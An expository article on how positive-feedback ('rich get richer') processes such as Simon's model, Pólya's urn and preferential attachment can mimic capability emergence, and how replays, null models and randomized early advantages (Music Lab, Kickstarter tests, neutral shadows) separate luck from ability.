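# Telling genuine capability emergence apart from rich-get-richer effects

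## What positive feedback produces without any competence

Capability emergence is the appearance of an ability that an AI system lacked before. A larger model may solve problems that smaller ones could not, a network may master a task abruptly partway through training, or a group of AI agents may manage something that none of its members can do alone. Researchers usually infer the new ability from a pattern, such as a jump in scores, a few agents far ahead of the rest, or a stable division into roles. Positive feedback, popularly called "rich get richer", is a process in which having more of something raises the chance of gaining more of it. It can produce all of these patterns among contenders of exactly equal ability. Statisticians have studied such processes for about a century.

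Two copies of the same AI agent are offered on a marketplace for small jobs. Neither has a record, so the first client chooses by tossing a coin. The second client sees that only one agent has finished a job and leans towards that one. The third client sees a longer record still. After a hundred jobs, one agent may have done ninety of them and be the clear leader, with a long history of completed work. Its work is no better than the other agent's, because the two are the same program, and the coin could as easily have favoured the other.

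Claiming that a leader really is better requires a definition of ability that does more than restate the leader's success. Research on language models has no agreed definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often infer a capability from success at tasks that supposedly require it, and sketches a stricter claim, that over a stated set of inputs the model's outputs approximate those of a function that does the task. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes in the wording of questions and prompts. Both definitions are useful, but neither covers where the performance comes from, which is the main difficulty when earlier success leads to later success. Here, a capability means an ability that improves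 results on a stated task and disappears when someone removes its supposed cause. The agent with ninety jobs fails this test, because both agents do equally well when their records are hidden and they are given the same new jobs.

Such tests need a null model, which keeps everything about a system except the cause under test and so shows what would appear without that cause. For the marketplace, the null model is a set of identical agents and clients who choose agents by their track records. If this model regularly produces ninety-to-ten splits, then a ninety-to-ten split in the real marketplace is no evidence of skill.

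A replay is an independent rerun of the same system from the same start, with only chance events differing. In a simulation or training run, the experimenter creates a replay by changing the seed, the number that fixes the random choices. An agent that wins nearly every replay probably wins because of something about itself, whereas luck and quality often explain a single history equally well.

Runs must start from the same conditions before differences between their outcomes can be attributed to chance. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which fifty shippers, each controlled by a commercial language model, choose among twenty carriers for thirty days. Each run drew a new set of carriers. The final concentration of business varied widely from run to run, and the researchers traced 76% of that variation to which market had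 been drawn. They note that isolating the effect of chance events within a run would require repeated runs with the same carriers.

### Heavy tails

A heavy tail is a distribution in which very large values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential. The best-known kind is a power law, in which the frequency of size x falls as x to a fixed negative power. In *On a class of skew distribution functions*, Simon (1955) found similar skewed shapes in word frequencies, the number of papers per scientist, and other data. He conjectured that the only thing such different phenomena could have in common was the structure of the underlying probability mechanism.

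His mechanism has one parameter, the rate of new entrants, a. Applied to the marketplace, it starts with one agent that has done one job. At each step another job arrives, and with probability a it goes to a newcomer. Otherwise the client picks a past job at random and hires whichever agent did it. An agent with forty past jobs is therefore forty times as likely to be hired as an agent with one, though no client has compared their work.

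*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2016) derives the power law in a few steps. An agent with S of the t jobs so far gains, on average, (1 - a)S/t of a job at the next step. Summing these gains over time shows that its record grows in proportion to (t / arrival time)^(1 - a). The nth agent arrives at around step n/a, so its record is roughly proportional to n^(-(1 - a)). Converting that ranking into a count of agents at each record length gives a power law with exponent 1 + 1/(1 - a). If one job in ten goes to a newcomer, a = 0.1 and the exponent is about 2.11, so a record ten times as long is only about 130 times as rare.

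In this model, which contains no ability of any kind, Dodds and colleagues also found an effect that Simon had missed. The first agent ends up larger than the power law predicts by a factor of about 1/a, or 100 when a is 0.01. About half of all entrants never get a second job. The average wait for one is infinite, and an entrant who could start with two jobs would have a great advantage. However, order of arrival is a poor predictor of an individual entrant's final rank. In a thousand simulations with a = 0.01, the middle 95% of final ranks covered two orders of magnitude for each entrant from about the tenth onwards.

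The sociologist Robert Merton described the human version in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, who kept observing that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He also described the "41st chair", a name that refers to the French Academy, which has only forty seats and so must leave out people as talented as its members. A limit on places separates winners sharply from everyone else even when they differ little or not at all.

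*A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, describes a process in which success makes further success more likely but failure carries no penalty, since not publishing a paper leaves no mark on a scientist's record. His simplest illustration is a game with an urn holding one red and one black ball. A player who draws red scores a success, puts the ball back with an extra red one, and draws again. A player who draws black stops. The chance of at least n successes is 1/(n + 1). Among 1,000 identical players, about 500 fail on the first draw, 100 score nine or more, ten score 99 or more, and one scores 999 or more.

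For citations, Price counted publication as a paper's first success, so that uncited papers could begin to gain citations. The resulting distribution has a tail with exponent m + 2, where 1/m is the average number of citations per paper. In a one-year citation index that average is about one, so the theory predicts an exponent near 3, and he measured 3.2. For a five-year index the prediction is close to 2, and he measured 2.1. The fit was worse for the quarterly index, where the prediction was 6 and he measured 5.3.

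According to the review *The structure and function of complex networks*, Price's idea remained largely unknown until Barabási and Albert rediscovered it decades later and renamed it preferential attachment. Their model, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, starts with a few nodes and adds one at a time. Each new node links to m existing nodes, and the probability of choosing a node is proportional to the number of links it already has. A node's links then grow as √(t/tᵢ), where t is the current time and tᵢ is when the node arrived. The number of nodes with k links falls as 1/k³, whatever the value of m.

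Barabási and Albert also built a null model in which the network still grows but newcomers choose their links at random. In that model, the tail becomes exponential and highly connected nodes practically vanish. The comparison shows what preferential attachment contributes inside the model, but it can't show that any real network grew this way. The exponents they reported for real networks ranged from about 2.1 for the web to about 4 for a power grid, so the basic model needs adjusting to match most of them.

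### Sudden transitions

In all three models, the chance of the next gain is proportional to past gains. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher relaxed this for two contenders in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*. They made the chance proportional to n to the power g, where n is what a contender already has and g sets the strength of the feedback.

Suppose one agent holds nine of the first ten jobs. At g = 1 its chance of getting the next job is 90%, the same as its share, so the share tends to stay put. At g = 1/2 the chance is only 75%, and the share drifts back towards a half. At g = 2 it is almost 99%, and the share climbs. In the long run, any g below 1 leads to equal shares and any g above 1 leads to one agent with almost everything. At exactly 1 the shares settle at a random value, and if both agents start with one job each, every split is equally likely: a 50–50 finish is no more probable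 than 95–5. (Drinea and colleagues describe g below 1 as negative feedback because leads shrink, although for g between 0 and 1 having more still raises the chance of the next gain.)

We can model each agent as having its own clock, with an average wait of 1/n^g between its nth job and the next. If g is above 1, these waits add up to a finite total. The agent that gets through all its waits first has a monopoly, because it has taken infinitely many jobs while the other still has a finite number. If g is 1 or less, the waits add up to infinity, and both agents keep getting work.

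This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour as one condition changes gradually. The transition is sharper in larger systems. If a platform slowly made track records more prominent, g might rise from 0.9 to 1.1, and the long-run outcome would change from equality to monopoly even though nobody's skill had changed.

The flip is easier to see when g is further above the threshold. With g = 2 and one job each at the start, there is an 86% chance that the loser has five or fewer of the first 1,000 jobs. The formula for a clean sweep implies that the winner of the first toss takes every later job more than half the time. With g = 1.1, the chance that one agent holds over 80% of the jobs is still below 80% after a million jobs. A real marketplace close to the threshold might look merely lopsided for a very long time.

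Positive feedback also tends to make early leads last. Drinea and colleagues calculate that if g = 2 and one agent starts with 200 jobs and the other with 100, the trailing agent's total will stop at about 200 on average, however many jobs follow. Oliveira proved more generally, in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, that when g is above 1, a contender with more than half of a large total will most likely keep its lead. This persistence of an early and possibly accidental advantage is called lock-in. Weaker feedback can also produce a lasting leader. When g is between 1/2 and 1, the shares even out, but according to *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, one contender eventually stays ahead for good.

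Adding newcomers to the model connects these results to the heavy tails. Chung, Handjani and Jungreis, in *Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem*, combined a steady supply of new entrants with the exponent g. At the boundary value g = 1, which corresponds to Simon's model, they got a smooth power law. Above 1, a single contender dominates, and nearly every later gain goes either to it or to a new entrant.

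### Specialization

Specialization means lasting differences in what the members of a group do. The same urn produces it if the contenders are two kinds of task that one worker divides their time between, say debugging and writing documentation. Each completed task makes the worker likelier to take that kind again, perhaps because practice makes it quicker or because a manager assigns work by past experience. With g above 1, the worker eventually does almost nothing but one kind of task.

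If twenty identical workers each go through this independently, on average ten will end up in each role. The result resembles a planned division of labour, although no worker paid attention to the others. If the process were repeated, about half of them would end up in the opposite role. Biologists apply a related idea, the response-threshold model, to insect colonies. In this model, doing a task can lower the stimulus a worker needs before doing it again.

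A solo test, which measures each worker alone and outside the group, can show whether such roles reflect skill. It will find no difference between the debuggers and the documentation writers if repetition only affects whom the manager asks. If repetition also makes people better at the task, the test will find a real difference, even though that difference began by accident.

### Reading a cause off a pattern

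The error in all these cases is to infer a cause from a pattern that several causes produce. People usually make it in favour of skill, but the inference to feedback can fail in the same way. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that researchers often take scale-free networks, those whose link counts follow a power law, as evidence of preferential attachment. Random graphs can have a power-law link distribution too, while differing from preferential-attachment networks in other respects. (Even deciding whether a tail follows a power law takes some statistical care.)

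The simulated freight market became concentrated without feedback. On the first day, before ratings or prices had responded to anything, the three most popular carriers drew between 62% and 96% of the shippers' first choices because the language models shared the same preferences. This was not a rich-get-richer effect, and full carriers and rising prices later spread much of the business out again. Ezaki and colleagues also tried a rule that picked carriers in proportion to their past jobs, the simplest form of preferential attachment, and over thirty days concentration stayed close to the level of random choice.

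Ability and feedback often both affect results. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured the economic capabilities of twenty language models by giving them equal funds and having them bid for stock and resell it over six rounds. Average profit over ten runs was 36,589 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7,619 for GPT-4o. The researchers describe the separation as self-reinforcing, since early success pays for later bids.

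The ten runs count in favour of a real difference in ability behind that gap, because if luck alone determined the winners, the lead would move around between runs and the averages would tend to draw together. The runs are weaker evidence about the size of the difference, because feedback can turn a small advantage into a large one. Running all twenty retailers on the same language model would show how far profits spread without any difference in ability. Even a real difference in ability may not be one of commercial judgment. One model earned nothing in any run because it never produced a valid bid.

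It is also a mistake to infer from feedback that competence is absent. Dodds and colleagues tested Simon's model on citations to papers with "scale-free networks" in the title, together with the founding paper by Barabási and Albert. The slope of the ranking implied a newcomer rate of 0.11 and the founding paper's excess over the rest implied 0.10, so a model in which all papers are equally good fit closely. But the first paper in a field may also be excellent, and the fit cannot separate the effect of quality from the effect of being first.

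*The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) treats the two effects in its title as distinct within one journal's citation network. It notes that under feedback alone, older papers should tend to have more citations. A later paper that overtakes older ones therefore hints at quality, but only weakly, because identical entrants in Simon's model end up with widely different ranks.

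Merton cited evidence that American physics rewarded the quality of research more than its quantity, and he thought Nobel prizes rarely went to inferior work. He also saw that recognition brings better facilities, which improve a scientist's chance of doing good work later. Two scientists who began as equals could differ in real ability twenty years later because one of them got credit for an early discovery.

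## Song downloads in parallel worlds: telling luck from quality by replay

Luck and ability sometimes explain a single history exactly equally well. The standard example is Pólya's urn, which began as a model of contagion, according to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024). The urn starts with one red and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If each colour is one of the two identical agents in the marketplace and each draw is a job, this is the g = 1 process, in which an agent's chance of the next job equals its share of past jobs.

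The sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does red, black, red, at 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. The order makes no difference because the total number of balls is always 2, 3, 4 and so on over successive draws, the number of red balls is 1, 2, 3 and so on over the red draws, and the number of black balls follows the same pattern over the black draws. A particular sequence with k reds in n draws therefore has probability k!(n - k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k.

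The sequence has the same probability without feedback if the red agent has a fixed chance p of winning each job because of how good it is, and p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a known p, the sequence has probability p^k × (1 - p)^(n - k). Averaging this over all values of p gives k!(n - k)!/(n + 1)!.

The formula can also be derived without calculus. Suppose n + 1 points fall at random on a line from 0 to 1. The first point marks p, and each later point counts as a win for red if it lands to the left of p. The first point is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order from left to right, so every number of wins from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). The n!/(k!(n - k)!) possible orders of k wins are equally likely, so dividing 1/(n + 1) by their number gives the formula.

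For eight reds in ten draws, the formula gives 8! × 2!/11! = 1/495 for each particular order, whether the cause is feedback or ability. There are 45 such orders, so the chance of eight reds in any order is 1/11. Both explanations also give a 75% chance that the next draw is red. With feedback, this is because the urn now holds nine red balls and three black ones. An observer who believes in fixed ability gets the same figure by updating on eight wins in ten.

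More draws don't help tell luck from quality. Eggenberger and Pólya proved that the share of red balls converges to a random limit, as *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* recounts. An agent with a steady 75% of a million jobs may have had a 75% chance of getting each job from the beginning, or may have acquired that chance through early luck. No statistical test on the sequence can distinguish the two accounts, because each possible sequence is equally probable under either one.

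This is an instance of de Finetti's theorem. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its outcomes never changes its probability. The theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is equivalent to picking a chance of "yes" at random from some distribution, then making independent draws with that chance. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) shows that for Pólya's urn this is a beta distribution. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, it is the uniform distribution used above.

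The equivalence holds only if feedback is exactly proportional. With g = 2, the probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, while that of red, black, red is 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05. Because the probability now depends on the order of the draws, enough histories would rule out a fixed ability, though not one that changes over time.

### What a second run adds

Replays separate ability from early luck because every replay starts again with two balls. An agent whose 75% chance comes from ability keeps that chance in each replay, while an agent that reached 75% through early luck goes back to 50%.

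Suppose that many songs each go through two replays of n draws. Under pure reinforcement, a song's share in one replay doesn't predict its share in the other, so the correlation across songs is zero. Under fixed ability, each song has the same p in both replays. The variance of p across songs is 1/12, and chance within a replay adds 1/(6n) on average. The correlation is the variance of p divided by the total variance, which is n/(n + 2), or 0.83 for ten draws and 0.98 for a hundred.

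When both causes contribute, the correlation between replays falls between the two extremes. Suppose each song's urn starts with ten balls, the eleven possible mixes of red and black are equally common, and each draw still adds a ball. The correlation is then 0.79 after ten draws and eventually levels off at 0.88. With ability alone it would approach 1, so a correlation that levels off well short of 1 is a sign that both causes contribute.

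The replays must also vary everything that might give an entrant an accidental advantage. In Simon's model, the first entrant has a huge advantage over the rest. If every replay kept the same order of arrival, the same entrant would tend to win each time, and its success would look like ability.

### Accidents, contagion and employment

Statisticians faced this problem long before anyone could rerun a social process. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked whether workers who had several accidents were especially prone to them. Their null model was the Poisson distribution, which describes how many accidents people have if everyone runs the same constant risk. Accident counts could depart from it because an accident changed a worker's liability to further accidents, or because workers differed in liability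 from the start. They thought both would be involved in reality.

One of Greenwood and Yule's tables covers 584 workers in a factory that made high-explosive shells. The Poisson distribution predicted that 379 would have no accidents and 36 would have two. The actual numbers were 397 and 47, and one worker had seven. The counts satisfactorily fitted a formula in which one accident raises the chance of another. But they refused to treat the fit as support for the theory behind the formula, partly because it implied that one worker's accident made the other workers safer.

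They were right to be careful, because better theories of both kinds can lead to the same table. Suppose each worker has a constant accident rate, and the rates vary between workers according to a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves over positive numbers. The accident counts then follow a negative binomial distribution. They also do so if all workers start with the same rate and each accident raises that worker's rate by a fixed amount. In 1943, William Feller called the first process apparent contagion and the second true contagion.

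Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, studied the employment of married women. Women who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future, which could have two causes. Under state dependence, working changes a woman's later chances of working, perhaps because she gains skills. Under heterogeneity, women differ in lasting ways that affect whether they work, and past work only reflects those differences. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman with showing that researchers need individual histories, not just totals, to separate the two.

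A temporary programme that keeps people in work can lower unemployment for years if being unemployed damages their prospects. But if the same people would have struggled anyway, the benefit ends with the programme.

Heckman illustrated state dependence with an urn in which drawing a red ball, which stands for working, adds red balls, but drawing a black ball adds nothing. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and each red draw adds one red ball, the chance of working and then not working is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while the chance of not working and then working is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If each woman had her own fixed chance of working, the two orders would be equally likely, so an excess of the second order among many women would be evidence of state dependence. Pólya's urn produces no such excess, because a black draw lowers the chance of red just as a red draw raises it.

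Even this test can wrongly indicate state dependence. If jobs became easier to find for everyone during the study, the second order would be more common even without it. Heckman also described an urn whose contents change at random between draws, regardless of what the player draws. Recent outcomes then predict the next one better than distant outcomes do, which can look as though experience affected later outcomes and the effect faded.

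His model allowed for both these shifting differences between women and an effect of experience. Earlier work still had an important effect on later work for women past their childbearing years, but the effect seemed weak for younger married women. Methods that controlled improperly for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect of experience.

### Estimating feedback and fitness together

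Each node in a growing network has its own history of gaining links, so researchers can compare nodes that have the same number of links. Suppose two scientists each have twenty collaborators, but one gains new ones twice as fast. The difference must come from something about the scientists or their circumstances, since their collaborator counts are equal. Network researchers use the term "fitness" for a node's intrinsic attractiveness.

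*Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2016) introduced PAFit, a method that estimates both effects together. It assumes that a node's chance of gaining the next link is proportional to A_k × η, where A_k depends only on k, the number of links the node already has, and η is the node's own fitness. There is a rich-get-richer effect if A_k rises with k, and a fit-get-richer effect if η varies between nodes.

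The method searches for the values of A_k and η that make the observed growth most probable. Because it estimates a separate number for every node and every value of k, it could easily fit noise, so it adds two penalties. One discourages a jagged A_k, and the other pulls every node's fitness towards 1. The researchers fit the first three-quarters of the new links with many different penalty strengths and keep the strengths that best predict the remaining quarter.

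In a simulated network where A_k was not a simple power of k, the average error in A_k was 0.004 with joint estimation and 0.04 when the researchers assumed that all nodes were equally fit. They then studied posts on Facebook users' walls from 2007 to 2009, in a network that grew to about 47,000 users and 877,000 posts. Users with more posts on their walls attracted more new ones, but the effect was weak, with a feedback exponent g of about 0.43. The estimated feedback was stronger when the researchers ignored fitness, because they were then attributing the effect of differences between users to popularity.

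Fitness largely explained how many posts a user gained, while the number of posts at the start mattered little. As a check, Pham and colleagues simulated the same network with proportional feedback, and in that simulation the initial counts clearly separated the users. They describe their comparison of the two effects as qualitative. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2017), in *PAFit*, applied the method to collaborations among network scientists, but found feedback close to proportional as well as differences in fitness.

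These results depend on A_k and η staying constant over time, although a scientist may become better at attracting collaborators. They also depend on the total number of new nodes and links being independent of the quantities the researchers are estimating. The researchers need to know the order in which links arrived, not just the final network.

PAFit also assumes that fitness has the same distribution for every node, regardless of when the node arrived. This avoids an ambiguity in growing networks that parallels de Finetti's equivalence. When attachment is exactly proportional, fixed hidden strengths can reproduce the growth perfectly, provided that later arrivals tend to have weaker ones. If early entrants to a field really were better than later ones, PAFit could mistake some of their quality for feedback.

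Final shares are particularly uninformative because different combinations of fitness and feedback can produce the same shares. *Spatial Dependence in Directed Preferential-Attachment Networks* (Li and Wang, 2026) studies a fixed set of nodes that repeatedly gain links, such as airports gaining flights. When g is below 1, a node with fitness w ends up with a share proportional to w^(1/(1 - g)). Suppose one airport has sixteen times as many departures as another. Without feedback (g = 0), its fitness must be sixteen times as high, but it only has to be four times as high if g is 0.5 and twice as high if g is 0.75.

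The order of events can separate these cases because feedback takes time to build up. Li and Wang therefore estimate g from the ordered history of links. Any such estimate depends on the assumed equation, and in real data a mistake in that equation can cause an error in either g or the fitnesses.

### The Music Lab

An experiment can produce the missing replays directly. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab where visitors could listen to, rate and download songs. Its 14,341 participants were mostly recruited from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

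The 48 songs came from unknown bands. The researchers sampled about 200 bands from a music-hosting site and excluded any that seemed too well known. They showed the final list to a college radio DJ and a music editor, and neither recognized a single band or song. Asking the participants whether they knew the bands would have been less reliable, since about 15% of those surveyed claimed to have at least heard of Peter on Fire, a band that did not exist.

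A fifth of the participants saw no information about others' choices. The experiment randomly assigned each of the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. This made each world a replay with the same songs and similar participants, but different early choices.

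The researchers did this twice. The first experiment had 7,149 participants and showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second had 7,192 participants and listed the songs in a single column, sorted in the social worlds from most to least downloaded. Each social world had about 700 participants, and the independent group had about 1,400.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent group. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in the second experiment, where popular songs were at the top of the page.

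The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 5% in another contributes a difference of three percentage points. Some variation would appear even without social influence, because different people visit each world. To find out how much, they split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. These splits are the null model because each half is about the same size as a social world but has no social influence. The social worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and the excess was larger in the second experiment.

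The researchers defined a song's quality as its market share in the independent group. On average, better songs did better in the social worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Listeners within each world tended to agree on their favourites, so someone who saw only one world would have found its hits easy to explain afterwards, even though listeners in another world showed the same apparent agreement about different songs.

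The second experiment differed from the first in more than one way. Sorting the songs made the leaders' popularity easier to see, but it also gave them more prominent positions, and a person may click the top item on a list without caring what others think. The share of female participants also rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues did not believe this had a substantial effect. Neither issue affects the comparison of worlds within an experiment, which is the main evidence that early chance events had lasting consequences.

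*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a later version of the market, with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The deception also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

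This recovery is hard to explain with an urn of identical balls, where a false lead is reinforced as much as a true one. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a possible mechanism. Many people follow the crowd, but enough others choose what they think is best to make the better option look more popular, which gives later people a reason to switch. Positive feedback, which at first held the better option back, then helps it, and given time it may come back from a small minority to take the lead.

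### Random early advantages

Replays keep the contenders the same and let early luck vary. Researchers can also create the luck themselves by giving a random half of the contenders an advantage. The two halves have the same quality on average, so any lasting difference between them must come from the advantage. In Pólya's urn, an extra red ball at the start raises red's expected share from one-half to two-thirds. If each draw depended only on fixed ability, a free win would not affect later draws.

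Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil ran experiments of this kind on four websites in 2014. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, describes the method and quotes the main results:

| Website | Sample | Random advantage | Later success without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new, unfunded projects | A donation | 39% and 70% attracted other donors; 1.11 and 2.49 later donations on average |
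| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews that the researchers judged very helpful | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 and 14.9 later positive ratings after 14 days |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1% of editors | An award | Noticeably more awards from other editors after a month |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 early-stage petitions | A dozen signatures | A weaker difference in the expected direction |

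These counts exclude the researchers' own gifts. On Epinions, 77% of reviews without the endorsement received a "very helpful" rating from others within two weeks, compared with 90% of reviews with it, according to the State University of New York. The researchers had chosen good reviews, so most would have done well anyway.

The petition result was not statistically significant, so Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated that experiment with a wider range of initial signatures, using 400 petitions that differed only in controlled ways. Petitions given more signatures at the start went on to attract more signers, but the effect was small. The abstract of *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* suggests that such feedback may play only a minor part in how petitions turn out.

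A further Kickstarter test varied the size of the gift. Other funders went on to back 32% of the projects that got nothing, 74% of those that got 1% of their goal from one donor, and 87% of those that got 4% from four donors. The researchers found a significant difference between no donor and one donor, but not between one and four.

That pattern is much weaker than proportional feedback. If later donors arrive at random at a constant rate, a 74% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of about 1.3 donors. Four times that average would give a chance above 99%, but the observed 87% corresponds to an average of only about 2.0. This calculation is rough because it treats all projects as equally appealing. A few hopeless projects would also hold the 87% down. Van de Rijt and his co-authors similarly concluded that cumulative advantage may not be able to produce extreme inequality without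 differences in quality or other lasting sources of advantage.

Random gifts show that early success can cause later success, but they don't explain why the leaders on a real website are ahead, because early success there isn't random. National Geographic noted of the 2014 experiments that if better projects tend to attract the first donors, feedback amplifies a small difference in quality. The first donation then partly reflects the project's quality, while also helping to bring in later donations.

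### What replays leave open

The Music Lab's measure of quality has several weaknesses. People in the independent group chose what to play from the names of the bands and songs. On average they listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs, and at least half listened to one or none. A song's share of downloads therefore reflects how attractive its name was as well as how much people liked the music. Listeners were more likely to download songs with higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.87), but that result covers only people who had already chosen to play the song.

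The measure is also noisy. In the first experiment, the independent group made 1,578 downloads, about 33 for each of the 48 songs. Chance would typically move a count of 33 up or down by about six. Some of the scatter in the plots of success against quality must come from this error, so quality probably predicted success better than the plots suggest. The differences between worlds are a firmer result because they don't depend on the quality measure.

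Success that repeats in every replay must come from something that stays the same across replays, but the cause may not be ability. In the simulated freight market, the shippers' language models shared preferences for particular carriers from the first day. Those carriers would probably start each replay popular, whether or not their service was better. Likewise, a song with a catchy title could do well in all eight worlds. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the suspected cause, for example by giving the same recordings different titles.

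Replays are also a poor measure of how large an advantage is. Li and Wang prove that when g is exactly 1 and one contender is fitter than all the others, that contender eventually takes everything, however small its edge. In principle, every replay could end with the same monopoly even though the winner was barely better, but this can take an extremely long time. If there are two contenders and one is 10% fitter, the ratio between their totals grows roughly as the eleventh root of the number of jobs so far, so the number of jobs must grow a hundred-billion-fold for the ratio to grow tenfold. Over any realistic period, most of the difference between replays would still come from early luck.

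Finally, even if the winner changes from replay to replay, the winner of a given replay may have become more able than its rivals if it learned from its early jobs. The same applies when researchers rerun a population of language models from the same start or retrain a network with a new seed. If the outcome changes, chance determined which outcome occurred, but the ability that emerged in a particular run may still be real.

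## Artificial evolution compared with runs without selection

Researchers who simulate evolution can replay a population's history or rerun it without natural selection. In these simulations, digital organisms copy themselves with occasional mutations, and some lineages become abundant and last a very long time. Copying alone produces the same pattern, so abundance and longevity do not by themselves show that a lineage was better adapted.

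Suppose 100 organisms each have a different genotype, or full set of inherited instructions. At each step, one organism picked at random copies itself, and the copy replaces another random organism. A genotype with ten members is ten times as likely to supply the next parent as a genotype with one. Simon's model has the same proportional feedback, but here the larger genotype is also ten times as likely to lose a member. A genotype's size therefore stays the same on average, but chance moves it up and down, and a genotype that reaches zero never returns. Eventually one genotype outlasts the other 99 by chance alone and holds all 100 places. Because the average never changes, a genotype's chance of being the last one equals its current share, which is 1% at the start and 30% for a genotype that has grown to 30 members.

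Biologists call this kind of null model, in which no variant is better than another, a neutral model. Motoo Kimura argued that most evolutionary change at the molecular level is random drift among equally good variants. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory of ecology gives every individual in a community of similar species the same chances of birth and death, and still produces a few common species and many rare ones. Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan found that random copying with occasional invention could explain the heavy-tailed popularity of first names, pottery designs and patents.

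Neutral models also predict how long variants last. Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, simulated a population in which random individuals reproduce with mutations and their children replace other random individuals. The average age of the genotypes was roughly inversely proportional to the mutation rate. Kimura's reasoning explains this. When mutations are rare, most of a genotype's lifetime passes before a successor appears. Halving the mutation rate therefore roughly doubles the typical lifetime without making any genotype better adapted.

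### Counting activity

In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) proposed a way to detect adaptation as it happens. Their simulated organisms, called bugs, search for food on a grid. Each bug has 1,024 genes that control its movement, one for every pattern of food it can sense nearby. A counter on each gene goes up by one whenever the bug uses that gene. Offspring inherit the counters along with the genes, and a mutation resets the affected gene's counter to zero. Since moving uses up food, a gene that bugs keep using for many generations presumably brings in at least as much food as it uses. A gene's survival alone is weaker evidence of adaptation, because useless genes can also survive for a long time.

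Many systems keep no record of use, so Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, counted age instead. A component, such as a genotype, gains one unit of activity for each time step in which it exists. They then calculated three evolutionary activity statistics:

- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is their total activity divided by diversity. It measures how much persistent material the system holds.
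- New activity adds up only the activity of components within a narrow band, and divides that by diversity. The band lies around the level at which persistence begins to count as evidence of adaptation, so the statistic measures how fast new successes arrive.

If three genotypes have ages of 2, 10 and 60, diversity is 3 and mean activity is 24. With a band from 8 to 12, only the second genotype counts towards new activity, which is 10/3, or about 3.3.

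These numbers mean little by themselves. Bedau and colleagues applied them to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. When the mutation rate is close to zero, a single genotype fills Echo's world and its age rises by one at every step, so mean activity grows without limit even though nothing is adapting.

### The neutral shadow

To find out how much activity arises without adaptation, Bedau and colleagues gave each Echo run a neutral shadow, a parallel population that copies the run's timing but selects at random:

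1. When an agent is born in Echo, a random member of the shadow population reproduces.
2. The child inherits its parent's genotype, unless a mutation gives it a new one. The mutation rate is the same as in Echo.
3. When an agent dies in Echo, a random member of the shadow population dies.
4. At the end, the researchers plot how common each level of activity was in the two populations and find where the curves cross.

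Shadow creatures do not eat, fight or trade. An abundant genotype still gets more births, because every individual is equally likely to be the parent. The shadow thus keeps the rich-get-richer effect of copying but removes any advantage a genotype gains from its merits.

In one run of five million steps, the curves crossed at an age of about 210,000 steps. Ages around 100,000 steps were relatively more common under random selection, even though a genotype that had survived that long would look impressive. The crossing point is also a lenient threshold, because a genotype of exactly that age is equally typical of both populations.

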